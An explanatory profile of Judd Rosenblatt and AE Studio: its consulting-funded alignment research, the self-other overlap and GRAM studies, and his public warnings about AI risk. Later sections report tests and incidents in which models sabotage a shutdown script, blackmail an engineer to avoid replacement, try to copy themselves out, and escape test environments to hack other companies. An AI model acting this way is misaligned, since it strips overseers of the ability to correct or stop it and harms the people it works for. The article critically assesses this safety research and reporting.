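# Judd Rosenblatt: leadership of AE Studio and public positions on AI risk

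## Rosenblatt's career and AE Studio's business

Judd Rosenblatt is the founder and chief executive of AE Studio, short for Agency Enterprise Studio, a software consultancy in Los Angeles. Most of its roughly 160 staff build software for clients, while about 25 work on AI alignment, the research problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AE pays for part of that research out of its consulting profits, and Rosenblatt argues in the press and in Washington that the country should spend far more on alignment. He is concerned about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. In Ami Magazine's *Judd Rosenblatt // Agency Enterprise Studio*, he says he went into AI to make sure "that it doesn't kill all of humanity."

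His place in the debate depends on that business arrangement. He employs people who build AI products, but maintains that his company has no stake in the race to build the most powerful systems. Audiences who might discount an academic or a campaigner therefore listen to him. *Judd Rosenblatt* (2026), eMerge Americas' conference biography, presents him as a businessman whose team advises American policymakers and defense officials. He came to the subject from outside computer science. He majored in Middle Eastern languages and civilizations at Yale, and his first company delivered sandwiches.

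### Crunchbutton

The sandwich was the Wenzel, a buffalo chicken grinder from Alpha Delta Pizza in New Haven. In April 2011, near the end of his time at Yale, Rosenblatt and three other students launched One Button Wenzel, a website that let a student order one for delivery with a single click. The site emailed each order to the restaurant. Alpha Delta's manager told the Yale Daily News that it brought in at least 50 Wenzel orders a night, and the restaurant had to hire another worker. Rosenblatt then relaunched the site as Crunchbutton with a high-school friend, Ian Webster, and added eight more restaurants. (Accounts of who founded it differ: The Daily Illini's *Crunchbutton, campus’s newest food delivery app, offers options from non-delivery restaurants* (2014) has David Klumpp and Devin Smith as his co-founders.)

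Rosenblatt traces the idea partly to a class with John Bargh, a Yale psychologist known for work on unconscious thought, who he says now works with him at AE. Crunchbutton offered a short list of popular dishes so that tired customers had little to decide. The Brown Daily Herald (2012) reported that it at first charged students nothing and took a cut from the restaurants. By April 2013 the company had five people, operated in Providence, New Haven and Washington, and had raised money from angel investors. Brown University was threatening legal action against it. Semyon Dukach, one of the investors, called the dispute "a total misunderstanding" in Xconomy's *A Sandwich, a Startup, and Soon, a Lawsuit?* (2013).

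Crunchbutton later added its own delivery drivers and began serving restaurants that did not deliver. The Oberlin Review's *Crunchbutton Comes to Oberlin* (2014) listed six locations in October 2014, with ten more colleges due by the end of the semester. A year later, the service cost students $3 an order, and Rosenblatt estimated its growth at about 30% a month in The Spectrum's *UB anticipates the arrival of Crunchbutton, a food delivery app*. His later figure of 50 campuses is consistent with that growth, but it is self-reported.

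Rosenblatt later told Ami Magazine that customers had placed several hundred thousand orders for the Wenzel alone, which also conflicts with his earlier figures. He had put total Wenzel sales at just over $60,000 in 2012 and just over $200,000 in 2015. With that many orders, the 2015 total would mean that each sandwich cost less than a dollar. At 50 orders a night, Alpha Delta would have needed about eleven years to reach even 200,000 orders. Someone probably confused dollars with orders in the retelling. The discrepancy is minor, but much of AE's history also comes from Rosenblatt's own accounts, so it helps to compare them with older records.

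Rosenblatt is the only source for how Crunchbutton ended. After five years the company had a chance to sell, but one restaurant chain accounted for a third of its orders, and what he calls "corporate politics" with that chain had left the founders in a weak bargaining position. They wound the business down instead.

### How client work pays for research

Rosenblatt founded AE in 2016. He says his household could live on his wife's salary as a software developer, so he could plan for the long term. This time he took no investors, saying he wanted to keep control of the company. The plan had several stages, and people he described it to thought it was crazy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, a 2024 podcast interview, he admits that they were right about his first attempt, when he started the consulting, the in-house start-ups and the research all at once and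 "did a terrible job of all of it." He then built them one at a time, beginning with the consulting.

Clients pay AE to design and build software. AE has named Samsung, Berkshire Hathaway, Walmart, Salesforce and Azul Airlines as clients, and it builds pricing models for Azul. Because AE has no outside shareholders expecting a return, its leadership can decide how to use the profit. Some of it funds start-ups that employees develop inside the company, which AE calls skunkworks. If one succeeds, AE can sell it, and the proceeds, along with consulting profit, fund research that may never earn anything.

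AE has completed that cycle at least once. Its employees built ElectricSMS, a tool that let people with subscriptions to coffee or protein bars skip or change an order by text message. In June 2021 ReCharge, a company that manages subscriptions for online shops, bought it for a "multi-million dollar" mix of cash and equity, according to the press release from ElectricSMS (2021). The sale is well supported, since ReCharge's chief executive, Oisin O'Connor, commented on it in the release, but neither side gave an exact price. There is no public account of how much the sale contributed to research.

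Figures for AE's size come almost entirely from the company. It reported 65 staff in June 2021, about 150 in late 2023 and over 160 in 2024. During 2025, AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* page gave a figure of about 160, while its alignment site gave about 120. AE Studio's 2026 job advert, *Alignment Research Manager*, gives 160, with a "core alignment team" of 25. As of November 2026, AE Studio's team page has profiles of more than 130 people, more than 25 of whom are listed as alignment researchers or alignment engineers, so the advert's figure for the alignment team, at least, looks right. The one outside estimate, in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* from Shallow Review, a directory of alignment research, is lower, at the equivalent of 15 full-time people.

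AE reported 75% revenue growth for 2020 and described itself as profitable in 2023, but it gave no totals in either case. It also said in 2023 that it donated 5% of revenue to charities. The job advert, which offers a US-based research manager $180,000 to $240,000 a year, gives a rough guide to research costs. At those rates, salaries for 25 researchers would total $4.5 million to $6 million, before computing costs. The true figure could easily be lower, since the advertised post is managerial.

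In the 2024 interview, Rosenblatt said that with this structure AE, unlike every other for-profit business involved in alignment, had no reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). AE Studio's profile on the alignment forums also describes the company as free from pressure to speed up AGI.

He is right about investors. AE has none who could vote to drop its research and pay dividends instead. But that does not necessarily make the founder the sole owner. AE's public descriptions do not give his share, and the job advert mentions an equity program for employees. AE also makes its money by building AI software, so it gains when better models make its products easier to sell, whether or not it trains those models itself.

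The research no longer depends on profits alone. In 2024 AE began doing paid work for alignment organizations, starting with Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the inside of AI models. In 2025 AE described its research as "self-funded and independent." By November 2026 the wording on its alignment page was "Independent and grant-funded." According to the job advert, profits still pay for research, but the manager AE is seeking would report progress to funders, so AE evidently uses both sources of money. The split is not public. The change somewhat weakens the original argument, because a research team that needs grants has to propose work that funders want to pay for.

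### From human agency to alignment

Rosenblatt started with the idea of "agency", the word in the company's name. He defines it as being able to do what you want when you want, without being manipulated into something else. A social media feed reduces people's agency when it keeps them scrolling longer than they meant to, while a tool that lets them cancel next month's coffee order increases it. He also thinks respecting agency is good for business, because customers who feel well treated come back and bring their friends.

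His evidence for the commercial half of that is thin. He cites a finding by Facebook's data scientists that features designed to prolong each session made people return less often. He also says ElectricSMS substantially cut merchants' revenue in the short run but raised what each customer spent over time. In the 2021 press release, O'Connor credited the same tool with a 10% increase in monthly recurring revenue. Both claims could be true if the gain came after the first wave of skipped orders, but neither man published the underlying data. The release also reported that retention was up to 18% better among customers who opted in than among those who did not, but people who sign up for a tool to manage their subscription may well be the ones who already meant to keep it.

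Rosenblatt's interest in agency first led him to brain–computer interfaces, devices that pass information directly between the brain and a machine. He thought there was a small chance that people would mainly use computers this way within his lifetime. If they did, a company funded by advertising could interrupt people mid-thought, so he wanted the software built on other principles. He also hoped that such devices might one day make people intelligent enough to solve problems they had been unable to solve, including AI alignment.

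AE began hiring for this work in 2021. It won the Neural Latents Benchmark, a competition in modelling recorded brain activity, released open-source tools and worked with the device makers Blackrock Neurotech and Forest Neurotech. Freeman interviewed AE's chief neuroscientist, Sumner Norman, for *Brain–computer interfaces* in *Physics World*. AE had entered a difficult field as an outsider and done respectably, which Rosenblatt later cited as a reason to think it could do the same in alignment.

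AE Studio's turn to alignment is usually dated to 2022, following the timeline on its alignment site. According to the site, the rapid succession of OpenAI's language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 convinced the company that powerful AI would arrive before brain–computer interfaces could make anyone smarter. But OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so the decision can hardly have been complete in 2022. In a talk from Foresight Institute's *Accellerating Human Agency with BCI @ WBE Workshop 2023* (2023), Rosenblatt still focused on how machine learning could speed up brain–computer interfaces, but he also asked whether alignment research was short of capital.

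Cameron Berg, a research scientist at AE, publicly announced the new plan on December 18, 2023, in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. The company was still recruiting its first alignment team. In the post, AE Studio conceded that readers might think it "has no business getting involved in alignment," and agreed with them. It also said that two of its engineers had won a best-paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety, for work they did before the company was involved in the field "in any serious way." This suggests that AE turned its concern into a program in 2023.

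Rosenblatt's explanation in the 2024 interview is mostly about time. AE used AI in its daily work, and he could see the technology moving faster than he had hoped. Brain–computer interfaces had gone better than he expected, but he still expected them to arrive too late. The company already had profits to spend and owed no one a return. He then applied a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. The test ranks problems by importance, tractability and how few people work on them. It led him to what AE calls neglected approaches, alignment ideas that look promising but get little money or attention from the field. He has not entirely given up on the earlier plan, and said in the same interview that solving alignment might still require substantial human augmentation.

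It is less certain how far back Rosenblatt's concern with AI goes. In the Ami Magazine profile, he says he founded the company partly to prevent human extinction by AI. According to AE's 2023 announcement, the original plan was to fund brain–computer interfaces, and the enhanced humans might then solve alignment, among other things. In the 2021 press release, the earliest of these documents, AE called brain–computer interfaces "one of the company's founding aspirations" and described projects in psychedelics, video fitness and travel, but did not mention AI risk. That omission proves little, because the release was about the sale of a text-messaging tool. The 2023 account is safer to rely on because it explains why a man worried about AI would spend his first research money on brain implants.

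### The AI Alignment Foundation

The AI Alignment Foundation describes itself as a 501(c)(3) charity founded by AE Studio to advance neglected research directions in alignment. Its projects overlap heavily with AE's. One is self-other overlap, a method AE's researchers developed to reduce deception by training a model to represent itself and others more similarly. The foundation lists the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI), the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among the funders of its portfolio, but doesn't give amounts.

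Anthropic's funding bears on Rosenblatt's claim of independence. AE's research began as an alternative to the incentives of the large AI companies, but it now receives some of its support from Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build the most capable models. AE's researchers also collaborate with Anthropic's staff. The funding does not give AE a share in Anthropic's success, and it may not make the research any worse.

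The AI Alignment Foundation and AE are running the *AI Alignment Hackathon* from December 7 to 12, 2026. Teams of up to three will run experiments on keeping AI aligned as it starts to improve itself. Online participants will compete for $2,000 in prizes, and no prior experience in AI safety is necessary.

It is unclear who runs the foundation. Neither its recruitment page nor the hackathon listing identifies any officers or directors. No available source lists Rosenblatt in a position there or shows whether he has a formal say over its grants. His company founded it, so he likely has some influence.

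## How AE Studio's leadership chooses its research

AE's leaders think that nobody yet knows which ideas will solve alignment and that most of the field's people and money go to only a few of them. In the 2023 post announcing their plan, Berg set three conditions for a neglected approach. It must have a reasonable chance of helping to keep a superintelligent AI from destroying humanity and, ideally, of making conscious beings freer and better off. Other researchers must not have explored it "satisfactorily," and AE must be able to contribute to it.

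The post listed ten examples as first guesses. One was to work out how the brain produces empathy and altruism, then build similar mechanisms into AI. Another was to train AI on signals read directly from people's brains. The tenth was to lobby the government to fund alignment research.

AE Studio has since come to prefer alignment methods that also make models more capable. It argues on its current alignment page that future models will keep learning after release, and that this will remove any alignment that doesn't also improve capability. Shallow Review describes AE's work as a search for methods that improve both alignment and capability. In 2023, an overlooked idea qualified even if it reduced performance somewhat, but such an idea would be harder to justify now.

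An idea can lack funding without being neglected in AE's sense. Researchers may have found a flaw in it, in which case its unpopularity is evidence against it, or someone may have already run the obvious experiment and found nothing. A commenter replying for AE under the 2023 post conceded that "some approaches are neglected for a good reason." The ten approaches on the list also vary in how neglected they are. Berg acknowledges in footnotes that provably safe architectures, AI designs that come with mathematical guarantees, are probably the least neglected of the ten. Another entry combines neuroscience with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability is one of the field's most popular subjects, so only the combination is neglected.

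### The portfolio argument

AE argues that backing many unlikely ideas at once raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If *n* ideas each have an independent chance *p* of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Berg's example, 100 ideas with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 such ideas, the chance exceeds 99%.

Those numbers describe the whole field's unexplored ideas, and a team as small as AE's can't pursue 100 of them. Twenty ideas with a 3% chance each would be closer to AE's scale. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.97^20, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one success. That result depends heavily on the assumptions:

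| Assumption about the twenty ideas | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 3% each, independent | 46% |
| 1% each, independent | 18% |
| 3% each on average, but all need a premise that is 50% likely to be true | 35% |
| 3% each on average, but all need a premise that is 20% likely to be true | 19% |
| 3% each, and all succeed or fail together | 3% |

In the third and fourth rows, every idea fails if the premise is false. If it is true, each idea's chance of success rises to 6% or 15%, which keeps the average at 3%. However many ideas are added, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed the chance that the premise is true. The chance that at least one of Berg's 100 ideas succeeds would fall from 63% to 20% if they all shared a premise with a one-in-five chance of being true.

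Berg called the model highly simplified and assumed independence "for the sake of simplicity." But three of the ten ideas on AE's list are not independent, because they all need much better brain–computer interfaces. AE had turned to alignment because its leaders expected those devices to arrive too late. If they were right, all three ideas probably fail together. Nobody can measure the 3% either. The arithmetic still supports choosing ideas that would fail for different reasons, which matters more than having many ideas.

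The formula also counts only successes. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to Berg's post, proposed that AE also estimate how likely each project is to do harm, since trying many projects is safe only if the harm each could do is limited. If each of twenty projects had an independent 1% chance of making matters worse, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. The reply singled out training on brain signals, because an AI might learn to produce the right signal in someone's brain instead of doing what the person wants. AE was sympathetic and said that a plan that couldn't avoid such risks wasn't viable. It also expected any boost to AI capabilities from its work to be negligible compared with what the industry was already doing. That is a fair answer to the worry about speeding up AI, but it doesn't address the risk that an AI would learn to manipulate people's brain signals.

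In the recruitment post *AE Studio is Hiring*, the company describes its strategy as "previously validated" by its work on brain–computer interfaces. But doing well in one field doesn't show that neglected ideas succeed more often than popular ones.

### The survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio's research portfolio makes more sense if mainstream alignment methods are likely to fail, and its evidence for that is a survey. According to its alignment page, fewer than 10% of alignment researchers expect existing methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. On an earlier version of the page, AE Studio attributed this view to "top alignment researchers" and linked to a survey it had run in early 2024.

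*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on about 125 respondents. AE recruited nearly all of them by posting a Google Form on LessWrong, and promised $40 to a safety organization for each eligible response. A reader commenting on the recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted. AE encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part.

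Most respondents were under 30, and roughly 40% had spent two years or more in the field. About 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. In the comments on a longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a reader who had quit the survey halfway through predicted that it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. AE replied that about 80% of the sample were funded for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also took part. It was a reasonable sample of working researchers who read LessWrong, but calling them "top" researchers overstated their standing.

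Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Berg and colleagues report that respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track. Neither write-up gives the percentage in its text, so readers have to get it from a chart or from the anonymized data in AE's *alignment survey dashboard*.

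Even if fewer than one in ten agreed, AE's claim differs slightly from the survey statement. The statement was about the field's progress, which includes methods nobody has invented yet, while AE's claim is about today's methods. This difference helps AE, because anyone who thinks today's methods are enough should also think the field is on track, so even fewer people should hold the view AE describes. The neutral option is more of a problem for the claim, because people who chose it neither agreed with the statement nor rejected it. In late 2026 AE still writes that researchers "believe" this about "today's methods," but the respondents were judging the field as it stood in early 2024.

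Respondents also agreed that existing research covers the possible approaches poorly, which is AE's central point, and they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. But they rated interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) highest among research directions and theoretical work lowest. Berg and colleagues thought that AE's own neglected approaches would probably all fall into the theoretical group. They suspect that researchers prefer work that brings quick, measurable and prestigious results. Another possible explanation is that respondents wanted the field to try new approaches but didn't think much of AE's.

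### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap went from the 2023 list to a published experiment in about a year. It was part of the list's first idea, which was to borrow from the brain's mechanisms for empathy. Neuroscientists have found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people do or feel something and when they watch someone else do or feel it. To deceive someone, a model has to keep its own information separate from the false belief it is creating in the other person. If training makes the model represent itself and others more similarly, deception should become harder.

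Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, including Rosenblatt, tested this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about someone else. They trained three language models further so that each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) became more alike for the two prompts. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room holds the valuable object, and the model can tell the truth or point to the wrong room. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.3% in Gemma-2-27B and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys-78B.

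Those are big drops, and the largest model ended up with the lowest rate. But this is a strange test of good behavior, because most people would want an assistant to lie to a burglar. A model that reveals where the valuables are has become more honest, but not clearly better aligned.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that the method is "primarily intuition-driven" and depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. If researchers pick the wrong activations, they may only be teaching the model to treat two similar sentences alike. Deception fell, so the training changed something that mattered in these scenarios, but not necessarily the model's concept of itself. The criticism is fair, although Kuhn and colleagues are promoting an alternative, which they have tried only in a small grid world with one agent to imitate and one randomly moving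 decoy.

The method also fits poorly with AE's newer preference for alignment that improves capability. Carauleanu and colleagues found no loss of general performance in Mistral-7B but a small loss in the two larger models. Such a loss is an alignment tax, the capability a developer gives up to make a system aligned.

### GRAM

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) does not clearly come from any idea on the 2023 list. It is meant for knowledge that can help or harm, such as virology. A developer can filter virology out of the training data, but then has to train a second model for vetted laboratories that need it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run. Eight of the eleven authors, including Rosenblatt, work at AE, and two work at Anthropic.

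They added a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time, from about half of the sensitive batches in the paper's main realistic test. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, instead describes the general weights as completely frozen during this step. On ordinary text the general weights always learn, and a random module is sometimes included so that the model learns to work with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in its own module, and a developer can remove it by deleting the module.

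The team scored each version by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 means the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did at the end of training, and 0.5 means as well as the ordinary model did halfway through.

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Four of the 48 story topics got their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics with the module switched on, and models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. With the module off, GRAM scored 0.77 and the filtered models 0.78. The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining each model on a small sample of the missing topics, which raised GRAM to 0.86 and the filtered models to 0.87. MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge from a trained model, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so it had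 mostly hidden the knowledge. A score of 0.77 still shows some ability, but much of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English.

They next trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the relatively rare programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to matching data filtering, with a fifth of the compute that filtering would need to train five versions. But LoRA, an existing technique that the team used to attach small add-ons to a model trained on filtered data, also came close.

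Two further results favor GRAM over LoRA. GRAM's modules worked well together, so one training run could supply all 16 combinations of the four subjects, whereas LoRA's add-ons interfered with each other. GRAM also coped better when the team removed the labels from half of the training data. It scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, where lower is better, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This may be the most useful finding in the paper, because real training data rarely has accurate labels. The team suggests, but has not confirmed, that a module that has started to specialize in a subject also absorbs unlabeled text about it. However, the team removed labels at random, and a real labeling system might keep missing the same kind of dangerous document.

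The last experiment tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between retained and deleted subjects widened as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, because the team trained only one model at each and got an anomalous virology score from the largest. The scores are also relative, while concern about biological weapons depends on a model's absolute ability. In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they have "forgotten."

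The research has other substantial limits. The team measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone carry out a dangerous task. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) to retrain the model on. Nobody knows how well the separation holds up after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with useful knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be."

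When the team posted the work on LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. One reply was that it would, partly because the developer of a closed model can monitor what users enter. Developers can't do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, yet the team suggests GRAM for such releases. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the work promising in the company's July 2026 position on open-weight models.

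GRAM is the better tested of AE's two results, and AE Studio reports that it earned a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. However, it is an awkward example of a neglected approach, because it builds on gradient routing, a 2024 method whose lead author, Alex Cloud, is one of GRAM's two Anthropic authors. Another group developed something similar at the same time, and Anthropic supplied computing power for the largest experiments. GRAM is also mainly a defense against misuse, because it controls what a model knows rather than what it tries to do. For example, deleting a misaligned model's virology module would remove that knowledge without correcting the misalignment.

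### Who decides

The people who work on AE's research are easier to identify than those who choose it. Diogo de Lucena is chief scientist. Mike Vaiana has been R&D director and Cameron Berg research director, but it is unclear whether either still holds that title. Rosenblatt, de Lucena and Vaiana co-wrote both the self-other overlap and GRAM papers. Berg worked on the first but not the second, and led the write-ups of the strategy and the survey.

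This suggests that all four have had a say. AE has not published any account of how it makes these decisions, so it is unclear who approves a project, who can stop one or what happens when the four disagree. Rosenblatt probably makes the final decision, because AE has no outside investors.

In his LessWrong comments, Rosenblatt writes that the biggest opportunities are often "the ones with the lowest probability of success." He also shared a favorite passage about protecting new ideas from other people's doubts and one's own. In July 2026 the Jewish newspaper The Forward profiled his search for neglected ideas. One of his questions was whether Judaism, which has survived by repeatedly reinventing itself, could teach researchers how to preserve an AI's values as the AI rewrites itself. AE has also supported a study of the languages that groups of AI agents invent, and has run experiments on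 whether models report being conscious.

A founder with his own money can try speculative research without first persuading a grant committee. Self-other overlap is a good example of why that freedom is useful. In 2023 it was little more than an analogy with human empathy, and a cautious funder could easily have turned it down. AE assigned researchers to it and had measurable results within a year.

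The drawback is that AE can spend money on an idea without anyone outside the company agreeing that it is sound. AE does seek outside opinions. More than a dozen people commented on drafts of the 2023 agenda, and AE offered prizes for ideas that experts rated highly. Conference referees and Anthropic's researchers have since examined GRAM, and grant funders now have some influence too. But referees only see work that has gone well enough to submit. By AE's own reasoning most of its bets should fail, and it does not appear to publish a list of the ones that have. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many attempts it took to produce self-other overlap and GRAM, or how readily Rosenblatt gives up on an idea he likes.

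## His warnings about AI and the case for funding alignment

Rosenblatt's public argument for spending more on alignment comes down to five claims:

1. AI is becoming more capable very quickly.
2. Nobody can look inside a model and confirm what it is really pursuing.
3. Current methods change how a model behaves without aligning the model underneath.
4. Very little money goes into solving this.
5. Alignment research also makes AI more capable, so spending on it pays.

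Many people who worry about AI would accept everything on that list except the claim that alignment has benefits beyond safety. Rosenblatt relies heavily on that claim because it lets him make the same case to those who fear extinction and those who mainly want America to beat China. "It's not really a trade-off," he said in a podcast interview that City Journal (2025) published in February 2025.

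### How fast AI is improving

In the same interview, Rosenblatt asked the host, Jordan McGillis, how much more capable AI would be in five years. McGillis guessed 10,000 times. Rosenblatt called this the low end and said the consensus seemed to be "somewhere between 10,000 and a million times more powerful," but did not say whose projections he meant. He expected the growth to come from better algorithms and more computing power.

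The range is less extreme than it sounds if "powerful" refers to those two inputs. Growth of 10,000-fold in five years requires about 6.3-fold growth a year, and a million-fold requires about 16-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the computation needed to reach the same performance falls to a sixth each year. Over five years, this compounds to about 7,800-fold. If developers also used 2.6 times as much computation each year, the combined five-year growth would be roughly a million-fold.

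A 7,800-fold gain in efficiency would let a developer match today's models at a tiny fraction of the cost, or build a better model for the same money, but it doesn't measure how much better that model would be. A model that now answers half the questions on an exam can at most double its score, and there is no agreed unit in which it could become 10,000 times more capable. So even in 2030 nobody will be able to say whether the forecast came true. Rosenblatt's argument doesn't depend on the number, only on AI improving faster than people learn to control it.

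### The shutdown tests

Rosenblatt told City Journal that a model might follow instructions only until it is powerful enough to kill us, and that we can't look inside it to rule this out. Four months later, his Wall Street Journal opinion article *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (Rosenblatt, 2025) described experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown and blackmailed an engineer.

The shutdown results came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behavior in AI. Its researchers gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. Rosenblatt reported that OpenAI's o3 model prevented this in 79 of 100 trials, and that it did so 7% of the time even when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Both figures match Palisade's results as given in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands,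 Sabotage Scripts* (2025). But he left out how other models did:

| Model | Sabotage in 100 runs, told to allow shutdown | Sabotage in 100 runs, without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 7 | 79 |
| OpenAI codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1 | 6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

The headline figure therefore comes from the most extreme model in the condition that made sabotage easier. Only OpenAI's models disobeyed a direct instruction. Any disobedience matters, because a developer would want none, but the difference between companies suggests that the behavior depends a good deal on how a company trains its models.

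Rosenblatt also opened the article with a mistake. He wrote that the model "rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down." In fact, o3 changed a separate shutdown script, not the model itself, as he correctly explained in his next paragraph. Readers who remember only the opening will think that an AI had started to modify itself, which would be a much bigger development.

Rosenblatt also went further than Palisade in explaining the cause, writing that o3 "simply concluded on its own that staying alive helped it achieve its other goals." Palisade hypothesized that OpenAI's training on math and coding problems may have accidentally rewarded getting around obstacles more than following instructions, because it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. A model with that tendency might remove a shutdown script for the same reason it would work around a software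 bug, without any wish to survive.

Critics blamed poor training incentives and ambiguous instructions, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade clarified the instructions and reran the tests. Some models still resisted shutdown, so it concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. Its September 2025 paper reported resistance from Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 as well as OpenAI's models. Models also resisted more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. This is some evidence for a survival drive, although a model could have learned the pattern from human stories about machines that fear death.

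The critics have a good case against Rosenblatt's phrase "survival instincts," but a weaker one against his conclusion. If ordinary training can accidentally teach a model to disable its off switch, developers have an alignment problem whether or not the model has such instincts.

### The blackmail test

The blackmail result came from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. When the emails described the replacement as more capable but with the same values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, the figure Rosenblatt cited. The rate was even higher when the emails implied that the replacement's values differed.

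The 84% figure depends on test conditions that Rosenblatt didn't mention. Anthropic had instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had designed the scenario to leave "no other options to increase its odds of survival" besides blackmailing the engineer. When the model had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Because the 84% comes from a scenario without those choices, it can't be read as the chance of blackmail in an ordinary office.

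Rosenblatt also wrote that the model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, written self-replicating malware and left messages for future versions of itself. The copying attempts occurred in a few runs, mostly when the model was about to undergo clearly harmful retraining. Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired to test an early version, reported the malware and the messages. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed, but it still advised against releasing that version at all. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it later reduced. It believed the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models, but it did not have results from the same tests to confirm this.

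Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk. It was judging its own product, but it also published the details that make Rosenblatt's summary look one-sided.

None of this shows a model hiding its goals. Claude Opus 4 nearly always described what it was doing openly, in text the researchers could read. Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception, which fits poorly with Rosenblatt's statement that models have "learned to behave as though they're aligned without actually being aligned." Still, Rosenblatt is right that nobody could rule out hidden goals. Anthropic acknowledged that they are by definition difficult to test for, and it had not yet used most of the tools it expects to need for examining a model's internals.

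### What happened in 2026

Atlanta public radio station WABE devoted a phone-in program to the article and noted critics' worry that claims about rogue models could cause unnecessary panic. Later events have weakened that criticism. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the solution to the test. Inquirer's *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment* reported that a system trained to look for security weaknesses had attacked the company on its own. Anthropic has also disclosed that its AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

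This incident is better evidence for Rosenblatt's warning than anything in his 2025 article, because the target was real. Experts quoted in Jewish World Review's *AI breaks free* thought it was the first such incident with significant consequences outside a test. But the model acted to complete its task, and there is no sign that it acted to preserve itself. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, said the danger was probably a failure to anticipate how powerful systems will interpret instructions, rather than a "science-fiction model turning evil". Palisade's hypothesis about obstacles fits the incident better than Rosenblatt's comparison with animals that evolved to avoid predators.

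### Whether training goes deep enough

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. AE Studio argues that RLHF and similar methods "shape how a model behaves; they don't align the model underneath." As evidence, it points out that people "jailbreak" new models (trick them into ignoring their safety training) within hours of release.

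Anthropic's report gives this some support. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would readily help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic largely fixed this by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out and making other changes. But when the model believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it generally kept trying. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and although Anthropic added a remedy very late, the final model still mostly behaved the same way. Anthropic was not very worried, because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its security.

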